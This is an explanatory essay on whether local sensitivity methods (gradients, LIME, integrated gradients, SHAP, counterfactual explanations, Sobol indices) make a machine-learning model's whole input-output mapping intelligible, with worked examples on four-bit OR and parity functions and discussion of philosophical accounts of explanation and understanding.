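# Explaining Outputs and Understanding Mappings: Can Local Sensitivity Analysis Make a Complex Model Intelligible?

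## What separates explaining an output from understanding a mapping

A trained machine-learning model is a function: numbers go in and a prediction comes out. A lender's model takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a probability of default. An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns a label. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as any fixed function that produces a prediction from a measurement x, given parameters that earlier data have settled. On their view a neural network and Newton's law of gravitation are the same kind of object, and differ only in size, form and implementation. The function itself, written f from here on, is the *mapping*, and each variable that goes into it is an *input*. (Many papers call an input a "feature".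 That word has a second use, for properties that a network comes to represent internally, and only the second use appears below.)

People ask two different questions about such a function. The first is which inputs a single output depended on. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her debt ratio has an answer to that question. The second is how the function as a whole turns inputs into outputs. An answer to that would let her work out, at least roughly, what the model would output for her sister, or for herself in five years. Boge (2025), in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, notes a similar ambiguity in the phrase "black box", which may refer to details of the model or of its outcomes.

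Local sensitivity analysis concerns a single output. An analyst takes one case, changes one input slightly (or flips it, if it is a yes-or-no input), and records how much the output moves. Doing this for every input gives a list of *local sensitivities*. An *attribution* is a related list, with one number per input, meant to give each input's share in one output. Both are usually *post-hoc* explanations, which means that a separate procedure computes them for an already trained model.

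Researchers disagree about whether such lists also help answer the question about the whole function. Many think that they don't for complex models, and that understanding requires breaking the mapping into parts and those parts into smaller ones. For example, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes attribution as explaining individual predictions through surface-level heuristics, with little insight into the model's internal mechanisms.

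### Rival vocabularies

The distinction is at least a decade old in machine learning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term. He sorted its possible meanings into two groups, *transparency*, which concerns how the model works, and *post-hoc interpretability*, which concerns, in his phrase, "what else can the model tell me?"

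Lipton divided transparency further into three kinds. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree picks out the patients with high blood pressure. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks.

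No class of models has all of this automatically. A linear model with enough inputs is not simulatable, and Lipton thought a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep decision tree. Individual weights can also be misleading. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

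Lipton classed local sensitivity as a post-hoc explanation. His example was the saliency map, which uses the gradient of the output with respect to an image to highlight the pixels whose change would most affect that output. He wrote that people use such maps because a neural network's full mapping is hard to describe succinctly. He also warned that a map holds only for one input, and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. This cannot happen in a linear model, because the output's sensitivity to each input is that input's weight in every case.

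*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency. Lipton used one of his terms, simulatability, for a property of a model, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it for the degree to which explanations help a simulator predict a model's outputs. Under the newer definition, a model that nobody could step through by hand might still count as highly simulatable.

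*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes adding mechanistic interpretability to Lipton's scheme, as distinct from both building readable models and post-hoc explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to find the parts and algorithms inside trained neural networks. The paper argues that the explanation is already in the network and can be extracted, whereas a post-hoc account may be an invented story that happens to match the network's behaviour on some inputs. Defining mechanistic interpretability this way cannot establish that networks do contain such explanations.

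The literature is inconsistent in its use of "explainability" and "interpretability", the obvious names for the two questions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions: that interpretable models are explainable by default, that explainable models are interpretable by default, and that the words are interchangeable. Gambhir and colleagues use interpretability for a model's inner workings and explainability for the ability to connect the model to existing scientific knowledge. *Clarifying Model Transparency* (2025) also uses interpretability for how a model functions at a systemic level.

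Official documents define the terms inconsistently. According to Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, the international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. This is close to asking which inputs mattered. But the *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) from NIST, the US standards institute, used "explainability" for whether people can easily understand a model's operations and "interpretability" for whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision, which nearly swaps the common meanings. A reader can therefore conclude very little from the bare claim that a system is explainable, which is why Lipton asked anyone making such a claim to define the term first.

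### What understanding would consist in

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) draw on the philosophy of explanation to argue that neural networks are already explainable, contrary to the usual complaint. Their example is a system that classifies breast tissue density from mammograms, built on an 18-layer image network. One can deduce its classification of a mammogram from the image's pixel values, a list of every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that the system assigns the most probable class. This satisfies Hempel and Oppenheim's "deductive-nomological" model, on which one explains an event by deducing it from a law together with particular facts. The list is far too long for anyone to take in, but a deduction with more premises is still a deduction, so on their view the classification is explained even if the network is too complex for people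 to understand.

People therefore lack *interpretation*, which Erasmus and colleagues define as the process of producing a more understandable explanation from an existing one. A local interpretation does this by covering fewer cases. Their example is an imagined network that has learned the absolute value function, h(x) = |x|. The simpler rule h(x) = x is exactly right for positive inputs, but at x = −3 it gives −3, while the network gives 3.

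This is a broad notion of explanation, and Erasmus and colleagues accept that it admits many unsatisfying ones. Philosophers who tie explanation to an audience would not call an unreadable list of weights an explanation. The argument still shows that a person can have a correct derivation of an output without any understanding of the function that produced it, and both sides can use that result.

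The most usable proposal for what it means to grasp a mapping comes from the philosophy of physics. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2003) offered a general criterion for when a scientific theory is intelligible. As *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) words it, a theory is intelligible for scientists in some context if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. For example, a physicist who hears that somebody has heated a sealed canister of gas knows, without calculating, that the pressure has gone up. Which theories meet this criterion depends on the scientists' skills and can change over time, so, as *Technological Understanding* (2025) stresses, intelligibility for de Regt is never an intrinsic property of a theory.

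*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* adopts the criterion because it lets one check whether scientists have understood an idea by looking at what they do with it. However, De Regt's later book presents the criterion as only one sufficient condition, so theories may be intelligible in other ways. A review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that just-so stories seem able to meet all his requirements for understanding a phenomenon. Similarly, a person may have fluent but wrong expectations about a model. The criterion also does not apply directly to a trained model, which is not a theory. It applies more naturally to a description of the mapping, which is intelligible to someone who can use it to say roughly what f does with new inputs, without running f.

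In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) prefer a test based on "what if" questions to simulatability. They propose that a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to an input will change the output. Anyone who can simulate the model can do this, but the reverse does not hold. Their main example is a linear model that judges whether a text is positive or negative by adding up a weight for each word. The weight on a word answers "what if the word had been omitted?" for every text that contains it. A sensitivity also describes the effect of a change, but one measured at a single case of a nonlinear model answers the question only for that case.

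The kind of understanding needed also depends on who is asking. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, hold that intelligibility is valuable only insofar as it serves someone's goals, and they distinguish three kinds. People whom a system affects, such as someone whose face it identifies, need to know which changes to the input would have changed the output. Users need to know what the system is for and where it works. Engineers need to know the internal causal process because they want to change it. Zhou and Danks think deep networks can meet the need of affected people, because test queries can reveal which inputs make a difference, but almost never meet the engineers' need, at least with the methods of 2020. They openly accept that, on their account, a false statement about a system can make it more intelligible if believing it helps a person reach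 her goals.

Their illustration of the affected person's knowledge requires more knowledge than it seems to. They point out that one can know that a system computes f(x, y) = x² − y² without knowing its algorithm, which might square both numbers and subtract, or multiply x + y by x − y. But someone who knows the formula knows the whole function. The local sensitivities at x = 3, y = 2 give much less information. The output there is 5, the sensitivity to x is 6 and the sensitivity to y is −4, but the linear function 6x − 4y − 5 has the same output and sensitivities at that point.

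From here on, *explainability* means the ability to say what a given output depended on, and *intelligibility* means a person's ability to grasp how a mapping works well enough to reason about new cases. *Local* refers to one case and its surroundings, and *global* refers to the whole range of inputs. These definitions leave open whether a person must know the algorithm inside the model to reason well about new cases, a point on which the main positions disagree.

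### OR and parity on four bits

Two functions show the gap. Each takes four inputs that are either 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible cases, from 0000 to 1111. OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Parity outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd.

At 0000, both functions output 0, and flipping any single input changes the output to 1. A local sensitivity analysis at 0000 therefore gives the same result for both functions, which is that changing any one input would have changed the output. This is a correct answer to the question of what this output depended on.

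| Number of ones | Cases | OR | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

OR and parity differ on 7 of the 16 cases, the six with two ones and 1111. Suppose a person has only the analysis at 0000 and must predict the output when two inputs switch to 1 together. The output is 1 under OR and 0 under parity, and she has no grounds for choosing between them. She therefore fails Weld and Bansal's test on the first question that involves more than one flip.

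The five outputs she knows are consistent with many functions. A function on four bits is a table with 16 entries, each 0 or 1, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions. The output at 0000 fixes one entry and leaves 2¹⁵ = 32,768 candidates. The four flips fix four more and leave 2¹¹ = 2,048, including OR and parity. The flips cover a smaller share of the table as inputs are added. With 20 bits, the table has 1,048,576 entries. After the first output, the 20 flips fix 20 of the remaining 1,048,575, or about one in 52,000.

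The count treats every possible table as a candidate, which nobody does with a real model. Someone who already knew that the function was either OR or AND could tell which by flipping a single input at 0000, because only OR would change to 1. So the example shows that the local analysis is insufficient by itself, and theorems about attribution methods extend this result. It doesn't show what a person could do with the same analysis and some background knowledge.

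A statement about sensitivities alone can describe parity completely once one output is known, which counts against reading the example as a verdict on sensitivities. The statement is that flipping any input changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. Any other case can be reached from 0000, where the output is 0, by switching on its ones in turn. Each switch changes the output, so it ends at 1 exactly when the number of ones is odd. (Without the one known output, the statement would also fit parity's mirror image, which gives 1 for an even number of ones.) The statement also passes de Regt's test easily, because anyone who knows it can see without consulting a table that changing two inputs leaves the output the same, on four bits or on 20.

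For OR, flipping any input at 0000 changes the output. Where exactly one input is 1, only flipping that input changes the output, and where two or more are 1, no single flip does. Another local analysis, at 0001, is enough to tell the two functions apart, because all four flips change parity's output there and only one changes OR's. This second analysis also cuts the 2,048 candidates to 256.

So the loss at 0000 may come from locality rather than from sensitivity itself. The sensitivities at all cases, plus one output, determine any function on bits, by the same walk from case to case. For an arbitrary function, this helps little. Four bits give 32 pairs of neighbouring cases, so the full record of sensitivities is longer than the 16-entry table it replaces, and even having the table doesn't amount to understanding the function. Parity is special because all 32 entries are the same, so one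 sentence covers them. Someone with sensitivities from a few cases still has to find such a sentence, if the function has one, and needs some reason to believe that it holds at the unchecked cases.

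## How local sensitivity methods work

Explaining one output requires comparing the case with other cases, and the common methods differ mainly in which other cases they involve. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods into two groups on this basis. The gradient and LIME depend on how the model behaves near the case. Integrated gradients and SHAP also depend on a *baseline*, a reference input or collection of inputs that may be far from the case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the methods that split an output into one share per input, and argues that the shares have no meaning apart from choices such as the baseline.

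### Gradients and LIME

The *gradient* is the list of slopes ∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ at the case x. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when one input moves slightly and the others stay fixed, so a small change h in input i changes the output by about h × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Saliency maps often leave out the signs of these slopes. One forward and one backward pass through a neural network give all the slopes, so this method needs the least computation, even for an image with many thousands of pixels.

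The slopes hold only for small changes. The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and is flat from then on, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0. This correctly shows that a slight change in x would not matter there. But the output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, so x clearly contributed to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function, written in another form, to argue that a gradient is not an adequate attribution. They require a nonzero share for an input if a case and its baseline differ only in that input and have different outputs. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the slopes over many copies of the case with random noise added. At x = 2 this helps only if some of the copies fall below 1.

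LIME ("Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations") needs no slopes, so it works on any model that one can run. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Redescribe the case in yes-or-no terms that a person can read. For a text, these are the words present. For an image, they are patches of similar pixels, each either left as it was or greyed out.
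2. Make many altered copies by switching off random subsets of the words or patches, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model g to the outputs by minimising the weighted squared error, Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², while allowing at most K words or patches to have a nonzero coefficient.

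The coefficients of g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words with the largest coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This one local explanation revealed a fault that was not apparent from the accuracy figure, but recognizing the fault required a reader to know already that these words were irrelevant.

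How local LIME is depends on σ. OR and parity on four bits, from the previous section, show how much σ can matter. To explain the output for 0000, LIME can describe each bit as left alone or flipped, run all 16 cases and fit a coefficient for each of the four bits. If σ is very small, only 0000 and its four neighbours count, and every bit's coefficient is 1 under both functions. If σ is very large, all 16 cases count equally, and a bit's coefficient is the average output with the bit flipped minus the average output without. For OR this is 1 − 7/8 = 1/8. For parity it is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, as though no bit mattered.

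The fit for parity is then a constant 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 in every case. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a function may be too nonlinear, even near the case, for any linear explanation to be faithful, and suggested showing users an estimate of how well g fits. A user who saw that estimate would know to disregard the zero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues also pointed out that the yes-or-no terms may not be able to express what the model does. For example, the presence or absence of image patches can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

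*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) treats LIME as an approximate gradient, which is reasonable when σ is small. This description fits images less well, because a photograph with half its patches greyed out is far from the original. Grey also acts as a reference value, so in practice LIME relies more on baselines than the division into two groups suggests.

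### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat stretches by averaging the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x, and then multiplying by the distance that the input has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The suggested baseline for images is an all-black picture. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of 1/2 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole output.

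Integrated gradients therefore divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the inputs. The shares always add up to that difference, a property called *completeness*. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. The function x² − y² from the previous section has an output of 5 at x = 3, y = 2, and its sensitivities there are 6 and −4. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give 9 to x and −4 to y, which sum to 5. (The sensitivity and the integrated gradient for y are both −4 by coincidence.) People sometimes multiply each sensitivity by its input instead, which takes less computation, but here that gives 18 and −8, which sum to 10.

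The 9 is how much the output would fall if x went to 0, rather than a rate of change, so integrated gradients are more useful for explaining how this case came to differ from the baseline. The gradient is better for predicting the effect of a small change. If x goes from 3 to 4, for example, the output rises by 7, and the sensitivity of 6 is a fair estimate of this.

Changing the baseline changes the shares. Sarpong and Commey use f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) as an example. From a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets 1/2. From a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. Both answers are valid because each compares (1, 1) with a different baseline.

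A second property, *linearity*, has two definitions. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote as an ensemble. Bilodeau and colleagues require that if a function is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, each input's attribution is what it would get from its own term alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are linear in both senses.

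Proponents of these methods often argue that a particular method is the only one that meets certain conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues borrow a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, according to which only *path methods* satisfy completeness, linearity and two further conditions. These methods add up slopes along some path from the baseline to the case. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal shares to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, state the theorem more carefully, and their version also allows averages over several paths, which weakens the argument for the straight line. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the line. A method that averages over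 the two possible orders of changing the inputs gives each of them 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

One of the two further conditions is that an input that never affects the output gets 0. The other, *implementation invariance*, matters more for the question of intelligibility. It requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however they compute it. The two ways of computing x² − y² from the previous section, by squaring or by factorising, must therefore both get 9 and −4. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the condition because attributions might otherwise carry information about the network's architecture. The condition is sensible if the goal is to describe f. But anyone who thinks that understanding a model requires knowing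 its parts cannot learn about those parts from such attributions.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP ("SHapley Additive exPlanations"), from a rule that game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose that an observer knows the model but not the case. Her best guess at the output is the model's average output. She then learns the values of the inputs one at a time and revises her expectation after each. SHAP credits each input with the revision that it caused. Because the size of the revision depends on what she already knew, SHAP averages it over all possible orders. If v(S) is the expected output once she knows the inputs in the set S, input i gets

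φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires v for all 2ⁿ sets of inputs, which Sarpong and Commey consider feasible for up to about 20 inputs. With more inputs, software uses a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression also gives Shapley values if the limit on the number of coefficients is removed and a particular formula replaces the closeness weights. They also proved that, for a linear explanation of this kind, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the shares account for the whole output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof takes v as given, and different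 choices of v lead to different SHAP values.

For the four-bit functions at 0000, let the bits be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Parity's average output is 1/2. It stays at 1/2 when an observer learns that one, two or three bits are 0, then falls to 0 with the last bit. Each bit comes last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets −1/2 × 1/4 = −1/8. OR's average output starts at 15/16 and falls to 7/8, 3/4, 1/2 and 0 as the observer learns the bits one by one. The average drop per step is 15/64, so each bit gets −15/64.

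SHAP thus gives different numbers for OR and parity, which could not be distinguished by flipping bits at 0000. However, the numbers reflect only each function's average output, 1/2 for parity and 15/16 for OR, because completeness fixes their total and the symmetry of the bits splits it evenly. All four inputs therefore tie for both functions. If the reference is the single case 1111, OR's bits get −1/4 each and parity's get 0, because parity outputs 0 at both 0000 and 1111 and there is no difference to divide.

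A SHAP value differs from a sensitivity even for a linear model. Lundberg and Lee show that if the inputs are independent, an input xᵢ with weight wᵢ has a SHAP value of wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ). A loan applicant with an average income would therefore have a SHAP value of 0 for income, however heavily the model weighs it. The gradient with respect to income would equal the weight on income for every applicant.

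Researchers disagree about how to define v(S) when inputs are correlated. The *observational* version, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages the model's output over cases with the same values for the inputs in S. The *interventional* version, E[f(x_S, X_rest)], fixes the inputs in S at those values and draws the rest from their usual distribution, ignoring any correlation with S. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational version but suggested approximating it by treating inputs as independent, which gives the interventional version.

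Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong. In their example, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the two input bits are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. At (1, 1), the output is 1/2 above its average. The observational version assigns 1/4 to each bit because learning either one reveals the other, even though the model ignores x₂. The interventional version assigns 1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. They argue that a model's inputs are the causes of its output, whatever the causal relations between the real-world things those inputs describe.

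However, the interventional version runs the model on cases that never occur, such as (1, 0) here. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports an argument that this may give incorrect explanations when inputs are highly correlated. It proposes using knowledge of how the inputs cause one another, and separating an input's direct effect on the output from its effect through other inputs. If the question is how f works, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, because a description of f that gives credit to x₂ is false. But a trained network's output on an impossible case may be an accident of training, and the interventional values will then partly reflect that accident.

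### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed *counterfactual explanations*. Such an explanation names some inputs and gives other values for them that would have led to a different output, with the remaining inputs unchanged. For example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved her loan at £45,000. The explanation doesn't assign shares to the inputs. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so one looks for the x′ that minimises a distance d(x, x′) among the cases where f(x′) is the desired output. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help people understand, contest or change decisions about themselves, and argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

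The method uses no baseline, but it may end far from the case, since the search continues until it finds a different output. The result depends on d, so someone has to decide, for instance, how many pounds of income count as much as one year of employment. Wachter and colleagues leave this choice open. They also say that several varied counterfactuals are often more helpful than the single nearest one, which might involve something the applicant cannot change.

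Giving up the nearest counterfactual loses information, because knowing which case is nearest also rules out every nearer one. If £45,000 is the lowest income above hers at which this applicant would have got the loan, the model would also have rejected her at every income in between. Similarly, no single flip changes the output of OR at 1111, so all four sensitivities are 0. The nearest case with a different output is 0000, four flips away. Someone who knows that it is the nearest also knows that the 14 cases in between all output 1, and therefore knows the whole function. At 0000, one flip is enough to change the output of both OR and parity, so the nearest counterfactuals reveal no more than the flips did. The inference also requires a search that has ruled out everything nearer, which is hard to guarantee for a large network.

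### Global sensitivity analysis

Engineers and scientists who analyse simulation models too complicated to follow by hand distinguish local analysis from *global sensitivity analysis*, which varies all the inputs together over their full ranges. Andrea Saltelli, a leading author on the subject, has criticised the common practice of starting from one point and changing one input at a time. This method cannot reveal an *interaction*, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another, because no two inputs move together. It also leaves most of the input space unexplored when there are many inputs. If each input runs from −1 to 1 and the analyst starts in the middle, all her cases lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube of possible cases. The ball fills 79% of the space with two inputs, but only about 0.25% with ten.

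The standard global measures are *Sobol indices*. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) describes the method, which writes f as a constant plus a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a term for all of them. If the inputs vary independently, the variance V of the output splits into corresponding pieces. The *first-order index* of input i is Vᵢ/V, the share of the variance that comes from that input alone. The *total-effect index* also includes every interaction involving that input. It equals 1 − V₋ᵢ/V, where V₋ᵢ is the variance of the expected output given all the other inputs.

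For parity on four uniform bits, knowing one bit leaves the expected output at 1/2, so every first-order index is 0. Knowing three bits also leaves it at 1/2, so V₋ᵢ is 0 and every total-effect index is 1. For OR, the output variance is 15/16 × 1/16 = 15/256. The expected output is 1 if a given bit is 1 and 7/8 if it is 0. The variance of these two values is 1/256, so the first-order index is 1/15. V₋ᵢ is 7/256, so the total-effect index is 8/15. The gap between the two indices shows that the bits interact, which single flips at 0000 could not show. Splitting the variance by the number of bits in each term gives more detail. The table also includes AND, which outputs 1 only at 1111.

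| Bits in the term | OR | AND | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/15 | 4/15 | 0 |
| 2 | 6/15 | 6/15 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/15 | 4/15 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/15 | 1/15 | 1 |

For yes-or-no functions like these, the total-effect index is a scaled average of local sensitivities. It equals the share of cases in which flipping the bit changes the output, divided by 4V, where V is the output's variance. Flipping a bit changes parity in all 16 cases, and 4V is 1, so the index is 1. Flipping a bit changes OR in only 2 of the 16 cases, and 4V is 15/64, so the index is 1/8 divided by 15/64, or 8/15. A global analysis can therefore consist of local measurements taken at every input.

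Measuring sensitivity across the whole input space takes a lot of computation. Miao and Matveev used 65,536 sample points to compute Sobol indices for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight clinical measurements. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices. A new network trained on these three and insulin was right about 80% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the original and 69% for one trained on the other four measurements. With 200 test patients, the difference between 80% and 82.5% is five people. Because these were new networks, the comparison is better evidence about which measurements help predict diabetes than about how the original network used them. For large image networks, Miao and Matveev judged the Sobol method practically impossible and went back to changing one pixel at a time.

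Sobol indices also don't show what form the interactions take. Parity is an exception, since parity and its negation are the only yes-or-no functions on four bits whose total-effect indices are all 1. But OR and AND have identical indices of every order, as the table shows. They share these indices with every other function that gives one output in a single case and the opposite output in the other 15, 32 functions in all. Yet OR and AND give different outputs in 14 of the 16 cases, and flipping one bit at 0000 distinguishes them because it changes the output of OR but not of AND.

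## The case that sensitivities do give understanding

Philosophers use *understanding-why* to mean understanding why a particular thing happened, such as the rejection of a loan application. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, takes this to be the kind of understanding at issue in explainable AI. Most arguments that local sensitivities give understanding are about understanding-why, and it takes further work to see whether they also apply to understanding the mapping as a whole.

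### What-if questions

The most direct argument uses the *interventionist* account of explanation, which the philosopher James Woodward did much to develop. On this account, explaining an outcome means saying how it would have differed if something else had been different. A sensitivity gives this information about a model's output.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the example of a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

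Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where U stands for unknown sources of error. This is nothing like a law of nature. It may be false of other plants, and a large quantity of water on the last day of the growing season will not make this one much taller. But suppose that changing the water and fertiliser by ΔX₁ and ΔX₂ would have changed the height by about a₁ΔX₁ + a₂ΔX₂. Hitchcock and Woodward then count the equation as explaining the height.

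A gradient or a LIME fit has the same form as the plant equation, and it is easier to establish. The account requires *interventions*, which are changes to X that affect Y only through X. An analyst can intervene on a model by editing one input and running it again, whereas a botanist needs a controlled experiment.

The account also allows local generalisations to explain, since Hitchcock and Woodward only require a generalisation to hold for changes within some neighbourhood of the actual values. Woodward (2000) had already argued in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that generalisations with exceptions or a limited range can explain.

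However, this defence doesn't cover every local method. A SHAP value averages over many changes, so it may not match the effect of any one of them. For example, for the parity of four bits, SHAP gives each bit −1/8 at 0000, although flipping any one bit changes the output by 1.

The defence also fails when all the sensitivities are zero. Hitchcock and Woodward require at least one change to X that would have changed Y. On their account, the four single-bit flips therefore do not explain OR's output at 1111. An explanation would have to mention what happens when all four bits change.

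### Explanatory depth

Hitchcock and Woodward ask why some explanations are deep, such as Newton's explanation of the tides, and others shallow, such as saying that salt dissolved because somebody put it in water. They propose that an explanation is deeper when its generalisation holds over a wider range of changes, because people can then use it to answer more what-if questions. They consider the plant equation only minimally explanatory. A theory of the physiology of growth would be deeper, since it would presumably still hold where the linear relationship fails.

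By this measure, a purely local sensitivity is a real explanation but a shallow one. At x = 3, y = 2, the output and sensitivities of x² − y² give the linear function 6x − 4y − 5. If y stays at 2 and x changes, the two functions compare as follows:

| x | x² − y² | 6x − 4y − 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 5.61 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 6 | 32 | 23 |
| 0 | −4 | −13 |

The formula x² − y² is deeper in another way. Galileo's law relates how far an object falls to how long it takes, and holds near the earth's surface. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they show what Galileo's law depends on and how it would differ on Mars. Hitchcock and Woodward think this is perhaps the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another. Similarly, the statement that the sensitivity to x is 6 holds only at x = 3, but the formula shows that the sensitivity is 2x for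 any x.

For Hitchcock and Woodward, the relevant range consists of changes to the system being explained. They imagine one neural circuit found in both snails and humans and another found in only one species of snail. Explanations that use the widespread circuit are no deeper just because they apply to more animals. With a trained model, though, every applicant is another setting of the inputs to the same function. An explanation that holds over a wide range of changes therefore also lets someone predict the model's outputs for other applicants, which is what intelligibility requires. So understanding one output and understanding the mapping are on a single scale, with a local sensitivity near the bottom.

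This measure does not require breaking the function into parts. The rule that flipping any input changes parity's output holds in all 16 cases, so no statement about parity's inputs and outputs could have a wider range. An explanation is also not deeper just because it describes smaller components. *Explanatory Depth* (2022) defends an account on which explanations in other sciences can be deeper than those in fundamental physics.

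Hitchcock and Woodward also accept an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, that one can improve an explanation by filling in the steps between cause and effect, such as how water affects a plant's growth processes. Sensitivities to inputs leave out these steps, no matter how many sensitivities an analyst collects. Kästner and Crook object that such piecemeal explanations do not show how a trained system works as a whole.

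A deeper explanation may also be less accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that in biology and the social sciences, generalisations based on direct evidence are often more accurate within their own domain than deeper theories. A simplified account of a whole credit model might be wrong about applicants close to the threshold, and such an applicant might then learn more from her own sensitivities.

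### Single events and contrasts

People seldom ask for deep explanations in everyday life. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, reports that people typically want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that they select one or two causes out of many. A short list of the inputs that mattered to one output looks like this kind of explanation.

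Gradients fit this description less well than counterfactual explanations do. A rejected applicant wants to know why the lender rejected her rather than approving her. The gradient with respect to income may be steep even if no realistic income would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to approval.

Páez notes in *Axe the X in XAI* that most theories of explanation in the philosophy of science, like local methods, are about explaining particular facts or events. A whole model is more like a law of nature, and Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in 1948 that they had no solution to the problem of explaining laws.

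Something can have the same object as a scientific explanation without being one, and Páez denies that explainable AI provides scientific explanations. He holds that a scientific explanation must be true. A simplified stand-in for a model always differs from it somewhere, because a perfect stand-in would make the original unnecessary.

This objection applies to stand-ins such as LIME's linear model, but not to sensitivities themselves. With OR at 0000, it is true that the output would have been 1 if the first bit had been 1. A linear function gives a false description of the model when somebody applies it to cases where the two disagree.

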